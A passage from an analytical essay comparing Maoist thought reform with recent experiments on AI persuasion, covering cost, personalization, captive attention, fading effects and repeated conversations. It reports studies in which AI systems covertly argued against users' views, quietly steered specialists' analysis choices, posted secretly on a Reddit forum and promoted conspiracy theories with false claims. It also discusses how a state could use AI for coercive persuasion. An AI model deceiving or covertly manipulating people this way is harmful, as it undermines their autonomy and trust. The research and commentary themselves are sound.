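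The extra words seem to have made the AI more persuasive because they contained more factual claims, true or not. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. The average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasiveness less well. Participants were also very bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong had almost no bearing on whether participants felt the partner had made things up.

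The experiment can't prove that claims were the cause, because slowing the AI down also made it more tedious to talk to. Participants said they enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood. But their ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as far, which is what one would expect if information accounted for most of the effect.

This explanation makes the AI's victory less relevant to thought reform. Speed is a great advantage in a 14-minute conversation, but the discussion in Vincent's cell went on all day, so a cadre could take an hour to get through 37 claims. The slowed AI's performance is therefore the better guide to what AI would add in a prison.

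AI could still give every prisoner an excellent opponent, whether he was in Beijing or in a remote county jail. At human speed, the AI was about as persuasive as coached champion debaters, who moved people about twice as far as random online workers did. The Party's persuaders were interrogators with three months' training and prisoners repeating what they had learned from a newspaper that morning.

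It is unclear whether Vincent needed a skilled persuader. He told Lifton that he had sincerely wondered why the Chinese Communists didn't confiscate all capitalist property, as the Soviets had. Another prisoner explained that China's capitalists had themselves suffered under imperialism and could be useful if they reformed. If Vincent was still unconvinced, he had to say that he didn't understand, and the others would bring more facts. In theory he could call for an inspector, but he never did, because that might have started another struggle. He accepted the answer instead. Better arguments might have convinced him, but his cellmates couldn't tell whether their arguments had worked, because he had good reason to say that they had.

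### The price of a persuader

The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost £32.67 in wages. The AI's running cost depends mainly on how much it reads and writes, which developers measure in word fragments called tokens. Six replies of 294 words each come to about 2,400 tokens, and rereading the conversation before each reply adds perhaps 10,000 more. At $25 per million tokens written and $5 per million read, about what a leading model cost in early 2026, the conversation costs 11 cents, or roughly 8p. The canvasser costs about four hundred times as much.

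On the same assumptions, Vincent's last long stretch of study, which took 4,000 to 7,000 hours, would cost £560,000 to £980,000 with a canvasser and about £1,400 to £2,500 with an AI.

The Party paid its cadres far less than £140 an hour, and it paid nothing to the cellmates who helped persuade prisoners. But it couldn't get large numbers of highly skilled people at any price, and every good cadre it sent to one prison was unavailable to another. AI removes that trade-off, because a second copy of a model is just as skilled as the first and costs no more to run.

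A government wouldn't need one of the leading models either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. One was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the small model send that one. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download Llama, so a developer that refused to let its own models do this work couldn't stop a government from using a different model.

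An AI persuader now costs much less than the listener's time. Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation, which is more than thirty times what the AI cost. A prison avoids the larger expense because it doesn't have to pay prisoners to listen.

### Does it help to know the person?

Many people worry that AI will persuade people by using detailed personal knowledge of them. Thought reform makes this seem plausible, because cadres went to great lengths to collect life histories. If that knowledge made the cadres effective, an AI that could draw on everyone's full autobiography would be a formidable persuader.

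In the 2025 trials, however, personal information made very little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues supplied it in three ways. Sometimes they put the participant's starting opinion, and their written explanation of it, into the model's instructions. Sometimes they trained models on earlier conversations labelled with details such as the participant's age, gender and party. Sometimes they trained the second model, which picked the best reply, to take all of this into account. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

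Telling a model to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked much better. It added 2.29 points compared with a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, so knowing the person was worth roughly as much as making one or two more claims. Some of the more psychological strategies did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which fits the argument to the listener's values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences without judging them.

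The 2026 experiments are consistent with this, although they didn't test personalization directly. In 71 per cent of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying mainly on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and careful listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts. The persuaders had chosen their own approaches, so perhaps those who were worse at arguing preferred to listen. But the AI's lead over these persuaders was just as large, even though it had no prior information about the people it talked to.

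The evidence is still thin. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies, only one of which had personalized the AI's messages, though they cite older research in marketing, politics and health in which tailoring a message did help. The trials also compared models with and without a file on the person they were talking to. A model without a file could still adapt to each reply, so the 0.43 points are only what the file added to that.

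More importantly, the files in these trials were tiny by the standards of thought reform. They held a paragraph of explanation and, at most, nine facts about the person. A cadre might have a 25,000-character life history, a year of daily reports from the cell and the denunciations of a man's friends. The trials used personal details to choose better arguments about a policy, whereas Vincent's judge used them to make the prisoner himself the subject. No trial involved trying to make people feel guilty about their own past. The results are good grounds for doubting that AI needs a dossier to shift opinions on taxes or immigration, but they are little evidence of whether a dossier would help it change how people see themselves.

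### The rest of a cadre's job

AI could do much of the cadre's desk work as well as the arguing. It could read a thousand autobiographies overnight, compare each with its previous version, and list the gaps. It could turn the daily reports from every study group into a note on each member. This would have saved the Party much skilled labour, and group leaders like Hu could no longer have protected their classmates by leaving things out.

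Software could also recommend which prisoners deserved better food or an early release, but a recommendation would matter to a prisoner only because the prison acted on it. Without guards to put Vincent's chains back on, his interrogator could only have argued with him. A prison that let software make the decisions would still have to pay guards to enforce them.

Setting an example is harder to automate. The magistrates in Hebei were persuasive partly because they could be killed for what they said, and a captured soldier who had changed sides could point to his own life as evidence. An AI can describe such a life but hasn't lived one. According to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive, so people evidently don't mind arguments from a machine. This helps a government less when it needs testimony, because "I used to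 think as you do" is worth something only if the speaker really did think that way.

The cellmate would be the hardest persuader to replace with AI, and evidence from Schein and colleagues suggests he mattered most. He ate the same food as the prisoner and also wanted to be released. The prisoner could come to identify with him, and could lose his good opinion. Software might make the cellmate more persuasive at almost no cost by coaching him on what to say, but the prison would still need a person in that role.

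Cadres also made sure everybody took part. Members of a Chinese study group had to voice their doubts about the official line, listen while others corrected them, and finally agree. Some complained that they had lost freedom of silence as well as freedom of speech. Participants in the 2026 experiments, by contrast, could end the conversation after the second exchange.

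## Confinement and captive attention

Vincent could not end a conversation. His confinement also kept him from rival information and from people who shared his old views, and it let officials punish him for disagreeing. Lifton called the control of information and communication "milieu control". According to the summary in *Dr. Robert J. Lifton's Eight Criteria for Thought Control*, it leaves a person largely isolated from society.

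The Party didn't always need to confine people to reform their thoughts. Some hotel porters confessed at a meeting on the stair landing every morning and went home at night, but they could hardly stay away from the meeting. Their attention was captive, meaning that they couldn't withdraw it without serious consequences. An AI system on somebody's phone doesn't confine the person either, and it usually has no power over their job, but it may still be able to produce some of the effects that confinement had.

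### Getting people to stay in the conversation

Experimenters usually pay participants to stay, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the researcher David Rand points out that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, which is hard to get people to do.

Some campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used language models to hold text-message conversations with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. The co-founder of one firm, Convos, told Deseret News (2026) that it sends mass texts and lets recipients write back at any time during the campaign.

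Few people reply to campaign messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites CBS figures from one campaign, which reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted a million people would get replies from 17,000, of whom 1,700 to 3,400 would stay for at least an hour.

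An hour is a long time to spend texting a political campaign, and a few thousand voters can decide a close race. But these people chose to take part, and many of them probably already liked the candidate or enjoyed arguing with a machine. Hu's revolutionary university had a thousand students, all obliged to take part. In one eight-hour day of study they gave the Party 8,000 hours of attention, while the million texts would produce perhaps a few thousand hours in total.

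The low reply rate is partly a problem with text messages. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that voters get so many texts that they have begun to ignore them. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the industry say that AI won't improve a limited and annoying tool. Politics as a subject also puts people off. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese digest of recent research, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

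AI does better where people have asked for an argument. Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post their opinions and invite others to challenge them. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there for about four months. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", or about one for every thirteen comments. Members award a delta to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view. But anyone who posts on such a forum has already accepted that he might be wrong, whereas Vincent's captors needed months to get him to that point.

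The difficulty of reaching people also limits how much money AI saves. A conversation with an AI costs about a four-hundredth of what a professional canvasser charges. But Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. They estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, a saving of roughly a quarter to a half. A prison would keep nearly all of the saving on conversations, because it would spend little on reaching people it already holds.

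Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI persuasion isn't working in the real world at all. He notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, with Republicans spending about 90 per cent of it, and that the polls nevertheless underestimated the Democrats by around four points in key races. This is weak evidence about conversations, because it concerns advertisements and because polls miss for many reasons. The reply rates are more informative, although they come from only one campaign.

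### Eight weeks of concealed persuasion

Many people already talk to a chatbot every day about other things, so whoever runs it could slip persuasion into those conversations without having to win anyone's attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested this with a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that he had built to argue covertly against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

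Eight weeks of concealed persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 of a standard deviation. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a two-choice question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The concealed persuasion may have had so little effect because it was concealed, or because participants encountered hardly any of it. People ask chatbots to fix spreadsheets and plan dinners, so economic policy may seldom have come up. If a concealed conversation about the policy worked as well as the open one, the whole effect in the first group could have come from about one participant in eleven having had such a conversation. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade.

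Other experiments suggest that hiding the intent to persuade doesn't weaken an argument. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments hid their aim and still won many extra signatures. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers told some participants that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, an estimated 1.8 points less than among people who hadn't been told, but the difference could easily be chance. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), however, found that preparing people for AI persuasion made them harder to persuade. If openness makes any difference, it seems to help the listener resist, so a concealed persuader should do at least as well as an open one with the same amount of talking.

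A concealed persuader can't argue as much as an open one. A chatbot that argued against tariffs when asked for a recipe would soon reveal its purpose, so it has to wait until the subject is relevant and then limit how much it argues. Low exposure is therefore probably the main reason for Kalla's result, but the concealment helped cause the low exposure.

Hidden influence can be much stronger when the subject is the user's own task. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had fifty specialists analyse data with the help of an AI agent and then recommend a policy. At each of four decisions about the analysis, the researchers tossed a coin to choose which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without telling the specialists. The specialists took the agent's side 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When later asked to justify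 their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. But these were technical choices with a reasonable case on either side, whereas Kalla's chatbot had to argue against people's existing views. The specialists may also have gone along with the agent to get the work done.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. A prison or an army can force people into one. Kalla's open conversation was a very mild version of a study session, since someone other than the participant decided to hold it and chose the topic. If a campaign texts a million people, 1,700 to 3,400 of them stay for an hour. If the conversation had the same effect on them, it would change 360 to 710 answers. If a government could make all million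 people have the conversation, it would change 210,000 answers.

The second figure assumes that captives would respond like paid volunteers. They might well respond less, because people who feel pressed to change often resist (psychologists call this reactance). Many captives would also give the answer the government wanted without believing it. Still, the gap between the two figures is so large that the figure for compulsion would remain far higher even if the effect on captives were much weaker.

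### Shutting out the other side

Keeping people in the conversation is of limited use if they can hear the opposite case afterwards. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how much difference that makes. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when the AI argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. People rated the AI as more collaborative, and its arguments as stronger, when it promoted the theory.

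The researchers then told the first of these groups that the AI had misled them, and had the model rebut its own false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4. One participant in that experiment began 49 per cent confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99 per cent after the first conversation and fell to 10 per cent after the correction.

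A single rebuttal thus removed the AI's whole effect and a little more. For anyone spreading false claims, keeping the rebuttal away from people could matter as much as arguing well. Schein and colleagues' grafted converts also lost their new beliefs, though more slowly, once they were home and could check what they had learned.

However, Costello and colleagues gave the correction immediately, to people who had started out undecided and had held their new belief for a few minutes. Nothing in their lives depended on that belief. Vincent had denounced his friends by the time he left prison, which gave him a strong reason to keep believing they were guilty. The correction also came with an admission that the AI had lied. A Chinese student in 1951 who heard a foreign broadcast contradict his cadre got no such admission and had to decide which of them to trust.

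There is also less to correct when the individual claims are true. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and its promotion of conspiracy theories became about two-thirds less effective. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory at all. But it still raised belief by 4.6 points on average, often by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Thought reform relied heavily on this sort of argument. The missionaries who worried for years about whether they had been agents of imperialism knew what they had done in China. Their captors had given them a new interpretation of it, and fact-checking could not have settled whether that interpretation was right.

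Outside a prison, a government can keep information from people only by controlling the services they use to find it. AI could make this easier. Huxiu warns that if people came to rely on one AI system for search, shopping and political news, its owner would gain enormous power even if each conversation had only a small effect. Kalla's experiment offers little reassurance here, because his chatbot was one biased source among many. If every assistant available in a country had the same bias, a user who checked one against another would get similarly biased answers from both.

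AI also makes it harder to keep information out. In the conspiracy experiments, the same kind of model produced both the deception and the correction, and the correction was just as easy to produce. A small model can run on a laptop without an internet connection, so a firewall can't block it once somebody has a copy. It would contain far more information about the outside world than any banned book a student could have hidden in 1951. The authorities could search for the laptop, but they would again need police to do it.

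### Family, friends and penalties

A chatbot cannot stop people from seeing sceptical relatives. The revolutionary universities limited such contact by having students live apart from their families for months, and the Chinese army made at least one recruit swear an oath renouncing his family. Some people may come to prefer a chatbot's company to their family's, but the government would have to rely on them to make that choice.

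Surveillance can weaken these ties indirectly, by making some people dangerous to know. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that officials in Xinjiang used to collect information about residents and to investigate those flagged by a central data system. The app directed officials' attention to people who used too much electricity, avoided the front door or didn't socialise with their neighbours. When a person can't know what the system will count against him, it is safest to drop any friend who might count against him. But he may still agree with that friend, and losing touch with people who share his views is far from adopting the government's.

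Software needs an institution behind it to punish anyone. *The Hottest App in China Teaches Citizens About Their Leader* (2019), in The New York Times, describes Study the Great Nation, an app that awarded points for reading articles, watching videos and passing quizzes about Xi Jinping's ideas. Schools shamed pupils with low scores, and some government offices made employees who fell behind write self-criticisms, much as the Yan'an schools had done. The pupils and employees were not locked up, but they gave the app part of their evenings because teachers and managers saw their scores.

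An app of that kind can record that a video has played but not whether anyone watched it. A language model could check by asking the user to explain the video, pointing out weaknesses in the answer and withholding points until the user had addressed them. A study group did roughly the same thing, but it needed ten people in a room. The user could still paste the questions into another language model and copy out its replies, whereas Hu's classmates had to write their own life histories.

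Penalties mainly affect what people say. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self* explains that an organisation can make a person highly "deployable" if he accepts its worldview, his peers report on him, and it can impose psychological, social or material sanctions. AI could do much of the reporting and some of the sanctioning, but the difficult part of thought reform was getting people to accept the worldview.

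In the last of Costello and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. (GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell.) Yet participants who talked to the first three models became little or no more willing to post in support of the theory on social media. Thought reform had the opposite effect, changing people's public statements much more than their beliefs. A plausible reason is that posting could have damaged the American participants' reputations, whereas Chinese prisoners who stayed silent risked losing food, sleep and their chance of release.

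### Adding AI where people are already captive

None of this helps people whom a state already holds. The state doesn't need AI to win their attention, because it can put a screen in the cell and require an hour of discussion before dinner. Employers have a weaker form of this power, since workers who walk out of compulsory training may lose their jobs. If a shortage of skilled persuaders was what limited thought reform in these places, AI could now fill it, and the poor reply rates of the American campaigns would be irrelevant.

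Surveillance could also make captivity cheaper. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes more than four people working forty hours a week. Software that watched a hundred cells and called a guard only when something happened would remove many of these posts. It could also do the listening that took up much of the time of Vincent's cellmates. The main result would probably be that a state could afford to hold more people, which would produce more converts even if the share who converted stayed the same.

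The camps in Xinjiang have already combined confinement, political teaching and automated surveillance. *China Cables* (2019), a set of leaked documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, includes a 2017 manual for running the camps. The manual required staff to keep dormitory doors locked, to cover dormitories and classrooms with cameras without blind spots, and to score detainees on their ideological change, their studies and their discipline. A bulletin in the same leak reported that in one week of June 2017 the regional data system picked out 24,412 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang, and that officials sent 15,683 of them for "education and training".

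In the Xinjiang documents, software helps choose whom to confine, and people do the teaching. These documents are several years older than the models in the persuasion experiments. There is little public evidence that any prison, camp or compulsory political course has used a chatbot to change its captives' beliefs. But a government that had put a persuasive AI in a camp would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has.

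Thought reform probably had enough captivity in the prisons. Vincent was held for years and was still wavering when he was released, so more cameras in his cell would have made little difference. Captive attention was much scarcer in workplaces and villages, where people went home every evening. An app backed by employers and schools could now capture much more of it.

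## Time, repetition and fading effects

An app can engage people every evening, but they still have to find the time for it. Vincent's reform took more than three years, and the last stretch of study alone filled several thousand hours. A course at a revolutionary university lasted about six months, or roughly 1,250 hours at eight hours a day, six days a week, and Hu's group often met for longer. People who kept their jobs attended study groups for one to four hours a day, or about 300 to 1,250 hours a year. At the upper end, an office could give its staff as many hours of study each year as a revolutionary university course, without sending anyone away.

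### What the time cost

The Party lost little when prisoners spent their time on thought reform, but it lost valuable work when engineers did. In a report of January 1956, printed in his *Selected Works*, Zhou Enlai proposed that intellectuals should have at least five of their six working days, or 40 hours a week, for their own professions. That would have left at most eight hours a week, or about 400 a year, for political study, necessary meetings and social activities combined.

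Zhou's complaint was mainly about pointless conferences and administrative routine, which took up more of a scientist's or writer's time the more famous he became. It isn't evidence that thought reform had been taking up much more than eight hours a week. But political study competed for the same hours, and China had few specialists to spare. Zhou called them the state's "most precious resource" and was annoyed that some sat idle in government offices.

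The political teaching was also badly distributed. Some intellectuals told the Party that they had to sit through the same long lecture repeatedly, while a larger number said they heard less than one a year. AI could easily fix this by tracking what each person had heard and moving on to something new, but the engineer would still lose his hour. The Party already got much of its persuaders' time without paying for it. The larger burden was the listeners' time, which AI would reduce only if it could produce the same change in fewer hours.

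Zhou called the study of Marxism-Leninism decisive, but said that taking part in events, such as land reform and the campaign to support the war in Korea, had the greatest and most direct effect on people's thinking. He wanted to send more of the waverers to see factories and villages for themselves. If he was right, a better lecturer would improve the less effective part of the programme.

### Diminishing conversions

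The Party put the same people through thought reform repeatedly. After the campaigns of 1951 and 1952, intellectuals had about two years of relative calm before the second wave began in 1954. Lifton proposed that thought reform was subject to "a law of diminishing conversions", under which repeated attempts to reform the same man were more likely to make him hostile than to rid him of his incorrect thoughts. Each new show of repentance also made his conversion harder to believe. Lifton estimated that the programme had been most effective in about 1951 or 1952, and that it had relied more on coercion and less on enthusiasm since.

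He called the hostility that reform provoked the "hostility of suffocation", and traced it to a basic human dislike of being controlled too closely. Psychologists would now call much of this reactance. Because people are reacting to the pressure, they may reject a view they would have accepted in casual conversation. A better argument doesn't necessarily help, since it may feel like more pressure. Hu, who came to hate the university while three cadres were giving him special attention, is a plausible example.

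Lifton's main evidence was the Hundred Flowers campaign. In the spring of 1957, after a year of hints, the Party pressed intellectuals to criticise its members and promised a campaign as gentle as "a mild rain". For about a month the intellectuals attacked almost everything about Communist rule. A lecturer in science warned that the masses would overthrow the Party. A Peking University professor called the term thought reform repulsive, and a high government official called the repeated re-education disgusting. The Party then turned on the critics, who recanted one after another. It promised intellectuals a refresher course in thought reform every year or even every six months. Lifton thought the leaders were on a treadmill, because they took every sign of weariness as proof that people needed more reform.

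The episode shows that several waves of reform had left a great deal of resentment, but it is weaker evidence that repetition caused it. Students were among the fiercest critics, although they had been through fewer rounds than their professors. In 1958 Lifton interviewed two students, whom he calls Li and Wang. Both had gone through thought reform at middle school and fully accepted it, and they said that nearly 90 per cent of students belonged to the Communist Youth Corps. By their account, news from abroad unsettled the students. Someone had found the text of Khrushchev's speech denouncing Stalin in a library copy of the New York *Daily Worker*, and many students went to read it. The Hungarian uprising troubled them too, and Li thought that only about a third accepted the Party's account of it without question. He compared their disillusion to a sincere believer's discovery that there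 is no God, which sounds more like disappointment than suffocation.

The official figures showed far fewer committed supporters in 1958 than in 1956, but they aren't conclusive either. Lifton suspected that the Party had exaggerated the decline to make intellectuals try harder.

Conversions could also have diminished without anyone becoming more hostile, because the people who are easiest to convert do so first. Suppose half of a thousand students can be converted, and each campaign converts half of the convertible students who remain. The first campaign converts 250 people, the second 125 and the third about 63. On this account, a fourth campaign would still help the Party somewhat, whereas on Lifton's account it would probably hurt the Party. The difference matters a great deal for AI, which makes it very cheap to repeat campaigns many times.

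Boredom is a third possibility, and the one AI is best suited to remove. A model can find new examples and answer an objection that a person raised last week. But someone who resents the Party's attempts to change him will probably resent them even when they are varied and well informed.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

Repetition would matter less if one conversation had a permanent effect. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate persuasive effect remained. That is quite high for a conversation of about nine minutes on a political subject that many participants had probably not thought about since.

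Much less of the effect remained after a longer interval. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to newer AI models, expert debaters, canvassers or ordinary online workers. Five to ten months had passed, with most people closer to ten. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

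The 1.9-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The researchers also hadn't preregistered this follow-up, meaning they hadn't publicly committed to a plan for it in advance. Still, the AI had done at least as well as the humans at producing a lasting change. An effect after ten months is hard to explain as people telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

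In the charity experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months after the conversation and again let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on this second gift. The AI's lead over the canvassers, 14.7p on the day of the conversation, was now 1.4p, which could easily have been chance.

Other studies suggest that the rate of fading depends on the subject and the kind of argument. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, followed people for eighteen weeks after GPT-3.5 had argued with them about free trade or a legal market in kidneys. Most of the change remained after a week. By seven weeks only the arguments that told a story still had an effect, although there was some change overall at eighteen weeks. In the immediate results,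 by contrast, packing a conversation with facts worked best. The stories' effect may have lasted longer because a story is easier to remember than 37 factual claims.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments did not fade over two weeks. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly, on a nine-point scale. For four of the acts, they then talked with a chatbot that tried to change their rating. For four others, they talked with a chatbot about something else. Where people had first judged an act severely, their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the chatbot tried to change it, and was 6.8 about two weeks later. Where they had first judged it leniently, the average rose from 3.2 to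 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings hardly changed after the control conversations.

These results are less impressive than they look. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer the same question twice. The control ratings began near the middle, so they had much less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this explanation out, but only 47 people returned for the follow-up, and the effects on how severely people would punish the acts were inconsistent. Two weeks is also short compared with the year some of Schein's grafted converts took to abandon their new opinions.

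In all these studies, people went back to ordinary lives in which they could hear other views. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore come from friends, newspapers and other chatbots. A Chinese student in 1951 went on hearing the Party's view every day, so the effect of the same conversation might have faded more slowly for him. Ten-month retention in Britain is a reasonable guide to retention in a released prisoner, but it probably underestimates retention inside a closed society.

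### Trials of repeated conversations

One way to deal with fading effects is to repeat the conversations. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had each participant discuss one subject with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. The subjects were climate change, anxiety about mathematics and health misinformation, and the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each conversation had ten exchanges. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

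*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the 770 Italians who completed the study changed their answers only slightly from week to week, typically by about 10 points. Those who began very convinced of their own arguments rarely became much less convinced. Yet many participants said the conversations had changed their opinion to a fair degree, and people who trusted language models more reported more change.

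The study was not designed to test whether repetition works, so this result doesn't show that it fails. The models had instructions to point out fallacies in people's arguments and stay on the subject, but no position to argue for. The website gave people prompts for challenging the AI, which may have helped them hold their ground. The study had no control group of people who didn't talk to an AI. It also measured conviction only after each conversation, so it would have missed any drop during the first one, when a new argument should have the most effect. Fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered were included in the results.

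The title's claim that AI can persuade "only" susceptible people therefore goes too far. It rests largely on what people said about their own opinions, and people who trust AI may be more willing to say it has influenced them. The study does show that a month of regular argument with a capable model doesn't automatically wear down people's resistance.

In another month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants discussed with an AI whether news items were true. They agreed with it 20.9 per cent of the time at the start and 28.5 per cent four weeks later, with most of the rise in the first two weeks. Their own reasoning in the conversations didn't measurably improve. The rise in agreement is the opposite of what Lifton's law would predict, but the AI was helping with a task, and nobody was trying to change who the participants were. It is also sensible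 to agree more often with a helper that is usually right.

Participants in Kalla's eight-week experiment also used a chatbot repeatedly, but they probably encountered too little persuasion for the results to show how repetition changes its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

### What a monthly conversation could add up to

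Suppose a person has one persuasive conversation a month, each adds 10 points to his support for a policy, and 40 per cent of any shift remains by the next conversation. After the first conversation, his support is up 10 points. A month later 4 of those points remain, and the second conversation brings the total to 14. The third brings it to 15.6 and the fourth to 16.2. After that it hardly rises, because he loses nearly as much each month as he gains.

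If each conversation adds *d* points and a share *r* survives until the next, the shift just after a conversation levels off at *d* / (1 − *r*). Here that is 10 / 0.6, or about 17 points, and it falls to about 7 just before the next conversation. Further conversations then only maintain the shift, and if they stop, less than 3 points remain after two months.

Talking more often raises the level. At the same rate of fading, about 81 per cent of a shift would survive a week, so the shift from weekly conversations would level off at around 52 points. With daily conversations it would level off at more than 300, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. So conversations must at some stage stop adding 10 points each, most likely because people have already heard the best arguments. Somebody who has studied the same doctrine all day for six months probably passed that stage long ago.

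If only 40 per cent of the effect survived each month, the AI's 12.9 points would have shrunk to about 0.1 after five months and a thousandth of a point after ten. At the ten-month follow-up, 1.9 points remained. At a constant rate of decay, that would require about 83 per cent to survive each month, twice the share measured in the 2025 trials. The two studies used different models and issues, which may account for some of the gap. The simpler explanation is that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts.

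Suppose, then, that 1.5 of the 10 points are permanent and the other 8.5 fade. If 4 points in total remain after a month, about 29 per cent of the fading part is left. The effect of a year of monthly conversations now depends on whether each one adds its own permanent 1.5 points or only renews the 1.5 points left by the first.

| Assumption | Just after the 12th conversation | One month later | Ten months later |
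|---|---|---|---|
| Everything fades at the same rate | 16.7 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| A small part lasts but doesn't add up | 13.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| A small part lasts and adds up | 30.0 | 21.5 | 18.0 |

The second and third rows are much the same after one conversation and differ only when conversations are repeated. If the lasting parts of each conversation's effect add up, a year of conversations would leave people 18 points from where they started, long after the last one. Given the uncertainty about the 1.9 points, this figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 31. At the earlier estimate of 8p for a 14-minute conversation, a year's computing would cost a government less than £1 per person. The conversations would take each person less than three hours, compared with the 400 hours a year that Zhou was prepared to leave for politics and meetings.

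Whether the effects add up depends partly on whose opinions changed. An average of 1.9 points could mean that nearly everyone moved by about 2 points, or that one person in twenty moved by 38 and the rest went back to their old opinion. In the first case, another conversation might well move everyone a little further. In the second, it might only persuade the same people again, and conversions would diminish for the same reason as in the example of the thousand students. New arguments might persuade people who had resisted the old ones, but reactance could also turn later gains into losses.

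A trial could settle much of this. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) shows that such a trial is feasible. Researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to one of three kinds of AI or to a control group with no AI, and those with an AI had twelve conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The study measured outcomes such as reliance on AI and satisfaction with social life, so it doesn't answer the persuasion question. A similar trial could use conversations about a single political position, add a comparison group that had only one conversation, and follow up a year later. That would show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

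Even the 18-point shift in the third row would fall well short of the new set of values the Party wanted. It would be a change of attitude toward one policy, and no study of repeated conversations has tested whether many such shifts would add up to new values.

### Does a machine provoke less resistance?

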